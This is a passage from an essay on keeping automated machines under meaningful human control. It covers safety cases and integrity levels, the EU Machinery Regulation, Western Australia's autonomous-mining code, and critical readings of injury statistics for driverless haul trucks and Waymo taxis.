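The main reply to the second view is that a right to intervene is worth little if nobody can use it in time. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, putting a person in or on the loop doesn't guarantee that they can do anything useful, particularly when the machine works at a speed and scale far beyond theirs. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often have to decide quickly on partial information and tend to passively accept whatever an automated system proposes. Finding out how often remote supervisors catch errors in practice takes experiments and accident records, but simple arithmetic already rules out some interventions.

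A person can prevent harm only by noticing the problem, understanding it and acting early enough for the process to respond before anyone gets hurt. Suppose the treated water at the waterworks spends 30 minutes in a tank before it enters the pipes. An alarm sounds after five minutes, and the operator takes ten minutes to confirm the fault and five more to close the outlet. She has ten minutes to spare. Without an alarm, the first warning may be a call from a hospital. There is no such margin with a haul truck travelling at 40 km/h. If a rock fell 15 metres ahead, the truck would reach it before even a driver in the cab could touch the brake.

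Supporters can accept that a truck should brake by itself, because a person can be in charge of safety without doing the braking. A sensible rule would let the machine stop by itself but allow only a person to restart it. A wrong restart can kill a fitter, whereas a stationary machine gives the person time to think. Where waiting is safe, the same reasoning supports requiring the machine to propose an action and wait for someone to approve it. Both arrangements reduce production, so a company under pressure will be tempted to weaken them.

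The rule works less well where stopping is dangerous. Shutting off a city's water leaves hospitals and fire crews without it, so the waterworks operator can't assume that stopping is harmless, though she has a few minutes to decide. If a process moves too fast for anyone to intervene and can't be stopped safely, a person can stay in charge only by deciding beforehand what the machine may do.

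## The case for letting machines act only within tested limits

Safety engineers routinely decide in advance what a machine may do. Before anyone switches a system on, they want evidence that all of it is safe, including its people, procedures and backup equipment. They care less about whether a person approves each action, since a badly designed process can poison a town even if an operator approves every step, and a shut-off valve can protect the town for decades without anyone's approval. On this view, a machine may act alone, but only in conditions for which somebody has shown that the system is safe.

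### From conditions of use to a safety case

In the imaginary waterworks, a learned model sets the chlorine dose. Before letting it do so unsupervised, engineers would write down the conditions of use. For example, the model may set the dose only when the river is between 2°C and 25°C, the flow is below a set maximum, and the water is no dirtier than in the training data. Outside these conditions, an older program or a person takes over, even if the model's answers still look sensible.

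A team then lists the hazards. In a hazard and operability study, a common method, the team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if there were too much of something, too little or none. Someone who asks what could dirty the river besides rain may think of a burst sewer on a dry day, a case that was not in the model's training data.

The plant also needs a safe state, which an organisation often has to pay to create. The waterworks can't safely cut off the city's water, so the company might build a reserve tank that supplies the city for twelve hours after the treatment plant's outlet closes.

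The next safeguard is an independent protection system. A second chlorine sensor, wired directly to the outlet valve, closes the valve whenever the chlorine level is too high or too low. The sensor doesn't use the model or its data, so it works whatever caused the bad dose.

The engineers put all this into a *safety case*, a documented argument backed by evidence. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a justification for claims about a system's safety in a given function and setting. Here the main claim would be that water leaving the plant is safe to drink under the listed conditions. Smaller claims, such as "the valve closes within 20 seconds", support it, and each needs test results or maintenance records. The main international standard for functional safety in cars requires a safety case, and Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety Act 2020* provides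 for them in petroleum and geothermal operations. The company that wants to run the plant usually writes the argument, which is a good reason to have an outsider look for the weakest claim.

Engineers need to keep checking the safety case after launch, because its assumptions may turn out to be false. If they assumed one dangerous control failure every ten years and then saw two in the first year, they should restrict the model until they know what went wrong. At the assumed rate, the chance of two or more failures in a year is only about 1 in 200.

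### How much protection is enough

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For protection equipment that rarely has to act, each level limits how often the equipment may fail when needed.

| Level | Dangerous failures when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
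| SIL 3 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Equipment in constant use, such as a truck's steering, has limits on failures per hour instead. The standard also governs how engineers design, test and maintain the equipment, so a low failure rate alone isn't enough to qualify for a level.

Suppose the waterworks' dosing control fails dangerously once in ten years, and the protection system fails on 0.5% of demands, which is within SIL 2. Badly treated water then reaches the city 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. A country with 200 such waterworks should expect this to happen at one of them about once a decade.

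Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Both sensors can fail together if they draw water through the same pipe and it clogs, or if a technician calibrates them with the same faulty test solution. A power cut or an intruder could also disable both. In 2017, the Triton malware targeted a petrochemical plant's protection system.

Let *c* be the share of dangerous control failures whose cause also defeats the protection. The expected number of dangerous events per year is then

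0.1 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.005].

If *c* is zero, this gives one event in 2,000 years. If *c* is 1%, it gives one in about 670 years, and if *c* is 10%, one in about 96. At 10%, the money would be better spent on a second pipe than on the protection system. Improving the protection system would achieve almost nothing, because the shared causes alone would produce a dangerous event every 100 years even if the system never failed for any other reason.

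### Why learned components are hard to certify

Engineers can measure a valve's failure rate by closing it repeatedly. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.5% of the time, they need about 600 trials without a failure. This is tedious but feasible, because each closing is much like the others. With a learned model, 600 successes are good evidence only if the trials resemble what the model will meet in use, and perhaps nobody knows how to choose such trials for a city street.

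It can also be unclear what counts as correct. Burton and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. Machine learning is attractive where this gap is wide, as in detecting pedestrians, because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like. But testers then have no complete specification to test against. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect, because developers who avoid writing the full specification must still show that the system has learned the behaviour people wanted.

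They also point out that a model's outputs can be unstable. In their example, a model gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives a 26% probability of a pedestrian and a 67% probability of a road sign.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by testing every possible input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a way to certify a neural network by running it on every allowed input, comparing each output with a known right answer, and correcting any that are wrong. This could suit a small controller. Four sensors with 100 possible readings each give 100 million combinations, which a computer checking 10,000 a second would finish in under three hours. The method can't work for cameras, because the number of possible images of just 100 by 100 pixels, in 256 shades of grey, has more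 than 24,000 digits.

The alternative is to leave the model uncertified and certify a simpler system that monitors it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this for cars. Engineers can verify the monitor, which checks the AI component's behaviour and triggers a safe state when that behaviour goes outside explicit limits. The safety case then relies much less on the model and more on the monitor to catch the model's errors. The approach works well at the waterworks, where the monitor only has to measure chlorine. It is harder when a camera misses a pedestrian, because the monitor needs another way to detect the pedestrian. Radar might work, but engineers would then have to show that fog, dirt or an odd posture won't cause both sensors to miss the pedestrian.

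### Right on average

A high average score is weak evidence that a system is dependable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google, measured the difference between average score and dependability in 18 general-purpose AI models. It gave them 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four close variants.

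The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers counted a family of four question variants as passed only if a model answered each variant correctly on all four tries, for sixteen correct answers in all. These models passed an average of 86% of families by that standard.

If a model that is right 97% of the time made its errors at random, it would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. This makes them more consistent, but it also means that repeating a test a model has passed won't reveal the case it fails. Testing similar cases may not reveal it either. In most of the question families where one of the twelve best models failed at all, it had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly every time.

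The errors also overlap between models. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, though they rarely missed the other three. If a company used one developer's model to check another's, the check could therefore be much less independent than the company thought.

The test covers general models answering single questions without tools, not plant controllers, which do a narrow job with known sensors. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right, and the researchers didn't test whether the same person would be right every time. A safety case for a chemical plant could use the test's method, though not its percentages. A supplier that quotes a single accuracy figure should also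 have to report how often its system gets every case right in a set of near-identical ones.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, EU law will require a third party to assess some safety components that use machine learning. Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery applies from that date and replaces a 2006 directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six higher-risk categories that need this assessment. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" and machines with such systems built in. The regulation as adopted in 2023 also bars a self-evolving control system from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space, which comes close to making tested limits a legal requirement.

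The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification firm, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after they enter service, or also those that stopped learning after training. Most systems in use are of the second kind. Intertek, which has a commercial interest in more certification, suggests that the term covers more systems than many technologists would assume.

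Social Europe describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. Under the narrow reading, the forklift could reach the warehouse without a compulsory outside assessment if its maker froze the model before sale. The broad reading offers workers better protection, because a frozen model can be just as wrong about a person it has never seen from that angle. There is still some case for treating frozen models more leniently, since the version that engineers test is the version that runs.

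The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make the Machinery Regulation the main technical framework for AI with a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Social Europe notes that manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act until the Commission adds the AI-specific requirements, but that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

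### Western Australia's code for autonomous mines

Mining provides a worked example of the whole procedure. Mine operators, equipment makers and the state regulator together wrote the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice for driverless trucks, loaders, drills and bulldozers. The department's *Autonomous safety code a world first* (2015) presented the code as the first of its kind. The code does not cover trains or remote operations centres such as the one in Perth.

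The code defines an autonomous machine as one that does its job "within a set of defined operations" without human intervention or direct control. The aim is for an autonomous mine to be at least as safe as a mine with drivers could reasonably be, even when machines lose contact with the control system.

Under the law of 2015, a company had to send the regulator a plan before introducing autonomous machines, even at an existing mine. The plan covered the system's limits, layers of protection and integrity level, and how the company would investigate failures. This is close to a safety case, though the code sets no integrity level and leaves companies to work out what they need from their own risk assessments.

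Autonomous machines work in a marked area with controlled entry points, apart from ordinary vehicles where possible. The Department of Mines and Petroleum suggests separate roads for light vehicles, since the collision-avoidance system has fewer chances to fail when vehicles meet less often. Repair crews need a safe area with physical and virtual boundaries, so that the control system also keeps the trucks out.

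**Change management.** An authorised person must approve each change to the design or settings beforehand, and the company then tests and records it. This covers changes to the mine as well as the software. The hazards listed in the code include an outdated survey plan and a junction that exists on the virtual map but not on the ground. In either case, the truck could follow its instructions perfectly and still cause a crash.

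If part of the system fails, the machines should shut down to a safe condition. Emergency procedures must allow staff to isolate all or part of the zone and shut down the machines in it. A member of the autonomous-mining team briefs rescuers before they go in. The code also lists the danger of restarting a truck remotely without knowing what is around it, so whoever decides on a restart needs a good view of the truck.

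The company must tell the regulator if a truck fails to stop on command, moves while the "all clear" is not in place, or leaves its zone because of a malfunction. It needn't report a truck that fails to start, which is only a nuisance. These reports can show, before anyone is killed, whether the failure rates assumed at the start were right.

The code isn't law, but a court trying a company for a safety offence can use an approved code as evidence of what people knew about a hazard, and rely on it to decide what precautions were reasonably practicable. A company may use another method if that method is at least as safe. If a controller restarted a truck without checking the cameras and the truck crushed a fitter, the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen this, because the code has listed the hazard since 2015.

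On 31 March 2022, new work health and safety laws replaced the safety parts of Western Australia's old mining laws, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum. The new Act keeps existing codes in effect as if the minister had approved them under it, and WorkSafe Western Australia still offers the 2015 text of *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*. A newer code, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026), has the same standing in court and covers mine traffic in general. It classes roads and other areas where mobile machinery operates as a principal mining hazard, one that could kill several people, so every mine needs a specific plan for them.

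### Dangers nobody foresaw

One objection to this approach is that people base the limits on cases they have already thought of. A hazard study can't list a hazard that nobody involved has imagined, and a test can't be designed to cover it. Burton and colleagues make this point about city streets, which are impossible to specify completely. The streets also keep changing, partly because people will behave differently once they are used to driverless cars.

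Supporters reply that engineers can limit the conditions in which a machine operates. They can allow a car to drive itself only on certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, or only in a part of a city they have mapped in detail. A mine can go further and close its roads to everyone else. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits make the machine less useful. Backup sensors also cost money.

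Good protection also works without identifying the cause of a problem. Suppose nobody at the waterworks thought of a sewer bursting on a dry day. Sewage uses up chlorine, so the level falls and the independent sensor still closes the valve. This protects against unforeseen causes of a known danger, but not against an unforeseen danger, such as a solvent spill that poisons the water without changing the chlorine level.

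The reply is convincing for a closed mine, where a truck that meets something strange can stop and wait. It is much weaker for a public road, because a car has to detect that it has left its tested conditions, and its sensors may miss the change. Burton and colleagues also warn that a completely safe state may not always be within reach. The rule of tested limits would keep driverless machines out of such places until there is evidence that they can operate safely there, even if people go on doing dangerous work there in the meantime.

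## Are fewer people hurt when machines take over?

Holding back driverless machines until they are shown to be safe could save or lose lives, depending on how often people get hurt with and without the machines. Open-pit mines have the longest record, because the first commercial driverless haul trucks started work in Chile and Australia in 2008. By 2022 there were 1,070 worldwide, including 706 in Australia, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*.

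### One mine, before and after

The most detailed study, *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022), follows one iron ore mine in Western Australia as it switched to driverless haul trucks. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), a review for NIOSH, identifies the mine as BHP's Jimblebar. The mine recorded 998 incidents involving a haul truck in the financial years 2014 to 2018. Across all trucks, the rate fell from about 590 incidents per million hours of driving in the first year to 51 in the last, a drop of 91%.

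There was no second mine for comparison, so the result also includes the effects of anything else that changed at Jimblebar in those years, such as better roads or different reporting habits. The rate also rose to 858 in the second year before it started to fall.

A different calculation in the same paper gives a much smaller gain. Over the whole period, trucks with drivers had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, which is 11% lower. The two calculations are also inconsistent. All the trucks combined averaged 921 incidents per million hours, yet none of the five yearly rates is above 858, and an average can't be higher than every figure that goes into it. Either hours or incidents were counted differently in the two calculations, or one of them contains a mistake. Until this is explained, the 91% is weak evidence of how much the driverless trucks helped.

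An "incident" could be a wrenched back or a truck drifting out of its lane with nobody near it, so the study's injury counts are a better measure of whether fewer people got hurt. The hours and injury rates below are calculated from the study's totals.

| | Trucks with drivers | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Hours driven (approximate) | 585,000 | 499,000 |
| Incidents per million hours | 968 | 866 |
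| Injuries to drivers or technicians | 136 | 3 |
| Injuries per million hours | 233 | 6 |

The injury rate was about 97% lower with driverless trucks. That rate is based on only three injuries, but even allowing for chance, the true rate was probably below 18 per million hours. The gap would still be very large if the hours were wrong by a factor of two.

Most of this gain came from taking the driver out of the truck. The largest group of incidents with ordinary trucks was back, shoulder and neck injuries, and the causes that Pascoe and colleagues describe include heavy loads dropping into the truck, long hours of sitting and rough roads. A remote driver would have avoided those injuries too. The injury figures therefore strongly support removing people from the danger, but they are little help in judging whether the machine made better driving decisions.

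The incident types provide some evidence about decisions. Drivers failed 74 times to give way to a vehicle that had priority. This never happened between driverless haul trucks, because the control system permits only one truck at a time to use a stretch of road. But driverless trucks left their lanes 190 times, usually because of wet roads, lost communications or sudden braking.

The records could distort the incident rates in either direction. The truck maker Komatsu points out in *AHS and Safety* that drivers don't always report near misses, whereas an automated system records everything. This raises the driverless count. Of the 432 driverless incidents, 135 were "proximity detections", in which the system detected that a truck and another machine might collide. But staff had also filed many driverless incidents under financial loss instead of safety, and the researchers found those only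 after widening their search. That filing makes sense if an empty truck damages only itself, but a manager who searches only for safety incidents will miss crashes that could have killed someone had they happened in a slightly different place.

### Comparing one mine with another

BHP reports a larger difference. In October 2022 Brandon Craig, the head of its Western Australian iron ore business, said that driverless trucks at Jimblebar had led to 75% fewer collision incidents than at the company's non-autonomous mines. He was speaking to investors and analysts about a plan to make roughly 85% of ore haulage driverless within four years, according to the mining magazine AMSJ. Companies usually present favorable safety figures at such meetings. Differences in layout, traffic and weather between the mines could also explain part of the gap, and without the number of collisions and the hours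 driven, outsiders can't tell how much of the 75% might be chance.

In Rio Tinto's comparison, its sites with driverless trucks had about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours, against 2.76 at sites with drivers, a tenfold difference. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so the figures may partly reflect differences between Australian mines and mines elsewhere. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* repeats the tenfold figure without that warning.

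Rio Tinto's near-miss rate also depends on what it counts as a near miss. Jimblebar's 135 proximity detections work out at about 270 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate. Driverless trucks at one company can't plausibly be a thousand times safer than at another, so the two companies must be counting very different things. The comparison within Rio Tinto is still useful if all its sites apply one definition equally strictly, but they may not if some log near misses automatically and others rely on drivers to report their own.

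Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* that their near-miss evidence comes only from Rio Tinto. They also present a simulation in which driverless haulage cut the probability of a collision from at least 0.9 to 0.22. A simulation can show why separating trucks should help, but its result depends on its designers' assumptions about how drivers behave.

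Company reporting and site differences could easily explain part of a tenfold gap, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. These factors are less likely to explain the whole gap, especially since the mechanism is plausible and the Jimblebar injury counts show a difference in the same direction.

Some of the benefit never appears in accident records. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite an estimate that automation in underground copper mines reduced exposure to diesel particulates by 16–20%. That is a modest gain for people's lungs, since most of the exposure remained.

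### New ways to get hurt

Western Australia's mining regulator publishes short summaries of incidents that companies report to it. For January 2010 to May 2021, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 that involved automated equipment: 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs. These counts aren't adjusted for operating hours, and the fleet was growing, so they can't be used to tell whether driverless trucks are more or less dangerous than ordinary ones. The summaries are useful because they describe how the new equipment goes wrong.

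**Wet roads.** In ten of the truck incidents, trucks lost grip on roads wet from rain or a water cart. In May 2018 a truck slid down a wet ramp, swung round about 90 degrees, reached dry ground and rolled onto the side of its cab. Two other trucks slid into driverless trucks. After a 2017 slide at 47 km/h on an overwatered ramp, engineers concluded that the truck had "operated as designed". A driver can see rain and slow down, and drivers at Jimblebar used to warn each other about bad stretches. The driverless trucks there could not sense a wet road, so they relied on traction control and on people in the mine to set lower speed limits.

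An autonomous truck stops when it loses its wireless connection. The sudden stop can be dangerous, and the moment of reconnection can be worse. At Jimblebar, sudden stops frequently sent trucks out of their lanes. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a truck lost its signal while reversing and stopped. When the signal returned, the truck's laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive denied that the autonomous system had failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reply that there was clearly an error of some kind involving the connection, and that a car with people in it could have been standing there. Mining Monthly's *Autonomous truck hits excavator at Qld mine* describes a similar case in Queensland, where an excavator operator had climbed out during a communications breakdown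 and was returning to the cab when the connection came back. The operator couldn't move the excavator's arm out of the truck's way in time.

People still draw the maps that the machines follow, and workers can be put in danger when a map is wrong or doesn't match the markings on the ground. In May 2018 somebody updated the boundary for an autonomous drill rig incorrectly, and the rig drove past a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers saw it coming and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a drill with an operator. At Jimblebar in August 2014, a control room operator directed a truck into a turning loop that existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted or marked the junction on the ground. The truck turned across the path of a water cart and they collided, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.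 In 2015 the state's code of practice listed this kind of mismatch as a hazard.

**Trucks that moved as workers boarded.** The most alarming case happened in December 2019. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) sets out the sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and several vehicles lost contact with the control system.
2. Two driverless trucks stopped. They still had a connection, but the system was holding them back from nearby vehicles that had lost theirs, by means of a virtual "safety bubble".
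3. Staff believed the trucks had lost contact too and could not restart by themselves. They sent two operators to drive them away.
4. Other staff were meanwhile deactivating the vehicles in the area. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared.
5. The trucks, now free to move, returned to their last command. They sounded their horns twice and drove forward as the operators were about to board.

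One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other jumped clear. Mode lights on the trucks showed that it was not safe to approach, but neither operator had noticed. The trucks' sensors did not detect a person about to climb aboard.

Nothing broke on either truck. They stopped when they should have and started when the system signalled that the way was clear. A safety study that examines only the effects of each part failing would probably miss this accident, which is why Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend additional methods that examine how people and machines interact. Part of the solution also has to be physical. Technicians don't have to be right about why a truck stopped if they can isolate it so that no command will move it.

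The most common incidents involved people in other vehicles. In 18 cases, somebody drove into the path that the system had reserved for a driverless truck, and in seven the vehicles collided. Several drivers had misread the screen meant to show where the trucks were going, and one was looking at the screen instead of the road. In another case, a light vehicle crossed a junction less than 10 metres from a truck that had braked for it, and the driver neither stopped nor reported it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that this driver trusted the truck to stop, but it might not have been able to on a wet road.

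Automation protected someone in at least one of the 61 incidents. Lightning struck an empty truck in January 2018, and a tyre exploded, damaging the cab where a driver would have been sitting.

### Incidents and deaths since 2024

In August 2025, a driverless truck travelling at about 46 km/h slid roughly 38 metres and stopped in the opposite lane, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025). The same bulletin reports that a haul truck lost control and hit a roadside bank, so such accidents are not limited to driverless trucks.

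In the same month, a union at the Escondida copper mine in Chile said that a driverless truck had hit a mechanical shovel and another had overturned. BHP had announced weeks earlier that it had finished automating 33 trucks and eight drills in one part of the mine. The union called the accidents a huge risk to workers' safety. Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues report in *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* that BHP replied that one of the accidents dated from March and that nobody had been exposed in the collision with the shovel. The union and BHP could both be right, because a crash that hurts nobody only because the area happened to be clear is still a sign of danger.

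Taking the drivers out of their trucks would have prevented two deaths in US mines. In October 2025, a miner died when the truck he was driving went over the bank beside a haul road and into a flooded pit, according to *October 28, 2025 Fatality* (2025), an alert from MSHA, the federal mine-safety regulator. In July 2026, another driver died in a collision between two haul trucks, a death that MSHA's *Fatality Alert* (2026) counts as the sixteenth in US mining that year.

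Early on 24 July 2026, a worker died in a collision between a haul truck and a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) gives only initial information, and it isn't clear whether the haul truck had a driver, so the death can't yet be counted on either side of the comparison. If the truck was driverless, this would be the kind of accident that the Western Australian near misses could have become.

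### How much does "zero injuries" prove?

Komatsu states in sponsored content in a mining magazine that there have been no injuries related to autonomous haul trucks since it brought its system to market in 2008. This may be true if it refers only to Komatsu's trucks, or only to people hit by a truck. It is false if it refers to every maker's trucks, because three technicians hurt themselves while working on driverless trucks at Jimblebar.

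Even a true zero has to be read against the amount of driving behind it. Suppose injuries happen at random at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *N* hours is then e^(−*rN*). Rates that would produce a zero less than 5% of the time are hard to believe, so the highest believable rate is the one for which

e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, or *rN* = ln 20 ≈ 3.

If no events occur in *N* hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/*N*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The limit is three injuries per thousand hours after a thousand hours without an injury, and 0.3 per million hours after ten million. Komatsu does not give the number of hours, so nobody can calculate a limit from its claim.

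Its competitor Caterpillar does provide a distance. Its fleet of more than 550 driverless trucks has covered 90 million miles without a lost-time injury, meaning one serious enough to keep someone off work, according to OpenAutonomy's *When Robots Collide* (2025). The upper limit on the rate is therefore one such injury per 30 million miles. If the trucks average 15 miles an hour, including time spent queuing, they have run for about six million hours, and the limit is 0.5 lost-time injuries per million hours.

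Ordinary trucks at Jimblebar injured their drivers about 233 times per million hours. Most of those injuries were probably minor, but even if only one in a hundred kept a driver off work, the rate would be 2.3 per million hours, more than four times the limit for the driverless fleet. If Caterpillar counts everyone and reports honestly, its record is good evidence that fewer people get hurt with driverless trucks.

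The same record can't show that fewer people die. If ordinary haul trucks killed one person per ten million hours, a fleet of them would have a better than even chance of killing nobody in six million hours, so a clean record over that time proves very little. To show with 95% confidence that driverless trucks are less deadly than that, Caterpillar would need 30 million hours without a death. At 6,000 hours per truck per year, its present fleet would need about seven more years to reach that total.

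The rule also assumes that the rate stays constant. A new version of the software or a wetter mine could change it, and the old hours would then be weaker evidence of the current rate.

### Coal deaths in China

National statistics avoid the problem of small numbers, but they reflect many causes besides automation. China's coal mines had 7.63 deaths per million tonnes produced in 1985 and 0.054 in 2024, a fall of more than 99%. Output rose more than fivefold over the same period, from 872 million to 4.78 billion tonnes, so these rates imply that annual deaths fell from about 6,650 to about 260.

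Robots explain little of the fall in the death rate in China's coal mines. China closed small mines, which tended to be the most dangerous, and built large mechanised ones, raising the average mine's capacity from less than 100,000 tonnes a year to more than 1.4 million. Engineers also became better at draining gas and predicting floods and rock bursts. Nearly all of the improvement came before China's national push for intelligent coal mines, which began only in 2020. Official statistics already put the death rate at 0.059 for that year.

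Deaths per tonne is also a misleading measure of the danger to a miner. If a new cutting machine lets the same crew produce ten times as much coal, the death rate per tonne falls by 90% even if every shift is as dangerous as before. Separating the effect of automation from these other changes requires comparing similar mines that automated at different times.

### The people still in the mine

Driverless haulage requires fewer than 0.8 people per truck, compared with 4.5 for a truck driven in shifts, according to Chimbwanda and colleagues. A fleet of 50 trucks would therefore need fewer than 40 people instead of 225. But companies told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had generally caused no redundancies, and mines needed more specialists in sensors, networks and software. The safety gain depends on how many of these people still work in the pit, as in the exposure calculation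 for the invented site.

The three injuries at Jimblebar show some of the ways people who work close to driverless trucks can get hurt. One person hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, a job that drivers used to do. A technician was injured when a truck's retarder, a kind of brake, came on suddenly during a test. Another had trouble switching a truck between modes and put a hand into a spinning laser sensor that looked stationary. Only the last of these hazards was entirely new, but all three people had to get close to a truck because it had no driver to look after it.

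Operators of other machines face a different risk. At Jimblebar, the bulldozers and other vehicles that clean up around the excavators accounted for 66 of the 432 driverless incidents, or 15%. The control system can move a truck's lane from one side of an excavator to the other, and operators who weren't watching their screens found trucks coming towards them through their work area. In New South Wales in 2019, a semi-automated bulldozer reversed into an occupied excavator, but the operator was unhurt.

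Mines can reduce this risk by keeping people and machines apart. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from semi-automated underground loaders, which they attribute partly to clearing everyone else out of the area. This has occasionally failed when somebody started a machine in a closed zone while people were at another rock face inside it. Clearing everyone out is much harder above ground, because roads need water and grading, and trucks need fuel.

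### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi takes only the driver out of danger, because passengers still ride in it and pedestrians and cyclists still share the street with it. Unlike the trucks at Jimblebar, a taxi can't make people much safer just by removing the driver, so it has to drive better than a person.

The best evidence that fewer people are hurt comes from Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers crashes up to January 2025 in cars with nobody at the wheel. These cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the eleven types of crash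 was significantly more common.

The human benchmark came from police crash reports and traffic estimates for the same areas, adjusted to match the types of road and vehicle. This is much fairer than a national average, which would include motorways and remote country roads. But the researchers work for Waymo, and the benchmark still includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars. A city deciding whether to replace its taxis should compare Waymo with sober professionals in modern vehicles.

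An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models. The study did not measure sober professional drivers separately, but they would have to be about ten times safer than the average driver of a recent model to match that record.

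Deaths are again too rare to show whether automation reduces them. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that driverless cars have not covered enough miles to show that they kill fewer people, and the rule of three supports him for this study. Even if no one had died in 56.7 million miles, the upper limit would be about 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, while the overall US traffic rate is a little over one. Waymo would need around 240 million miles without a death to bring that limit below the US rate. It passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, so the question is closer to being answered for taxis than for haul trucks.

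Averages can also hide a fault that many cars share. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported a series of similar violations, and Waymo issued a software recall in December. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, began its own inquiry in January 2026. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but their mistakes are separate. A fault in Waymo's software can recur at every bus stop until it is corrected, although the correction then reaches the whole fleet.

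Also in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, and the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under six before the impact. The company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. If that is right, automation made the injury less serious, but the estimate is Waymo's own and concerns a hypothetical driver.

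A mine can train the people who work near its automated trucks and keep everyone else away, but a city can't train a child outside a school to stay safe around automated vehicles or keep the child away from them. Automation may well reduce the total number of people hurt, but the bystanders who remain at risk did not choose the machines, earn nothing from them and can do very little to protect themselves from their errors.

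## Can a remote supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

When an automated machine endangers a bystander, the last person able to stop it may be a remote supervisor watching a screen. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that person is often badly placed to help. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable, but they still leave the operators the tasks they don't know how to automate, which in practice means watching for faults and taking over when one appears.

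Taking over from the machine is harder than running the plant by hand all the time. A practised operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an unpractised one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. A skilled operator may lose this ability after months of watching, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own corrections. She also takes over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. More reliable machines make this worse because she gets less practice when faults are rare. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

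The paper is about process plants and aircraft of the early 1980s, but its argument doesn't depend on the technology. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies the same idea to the usual remedies, including training and procedures, which can also worsen the problem they were meant to solve.

### Why people miss faults

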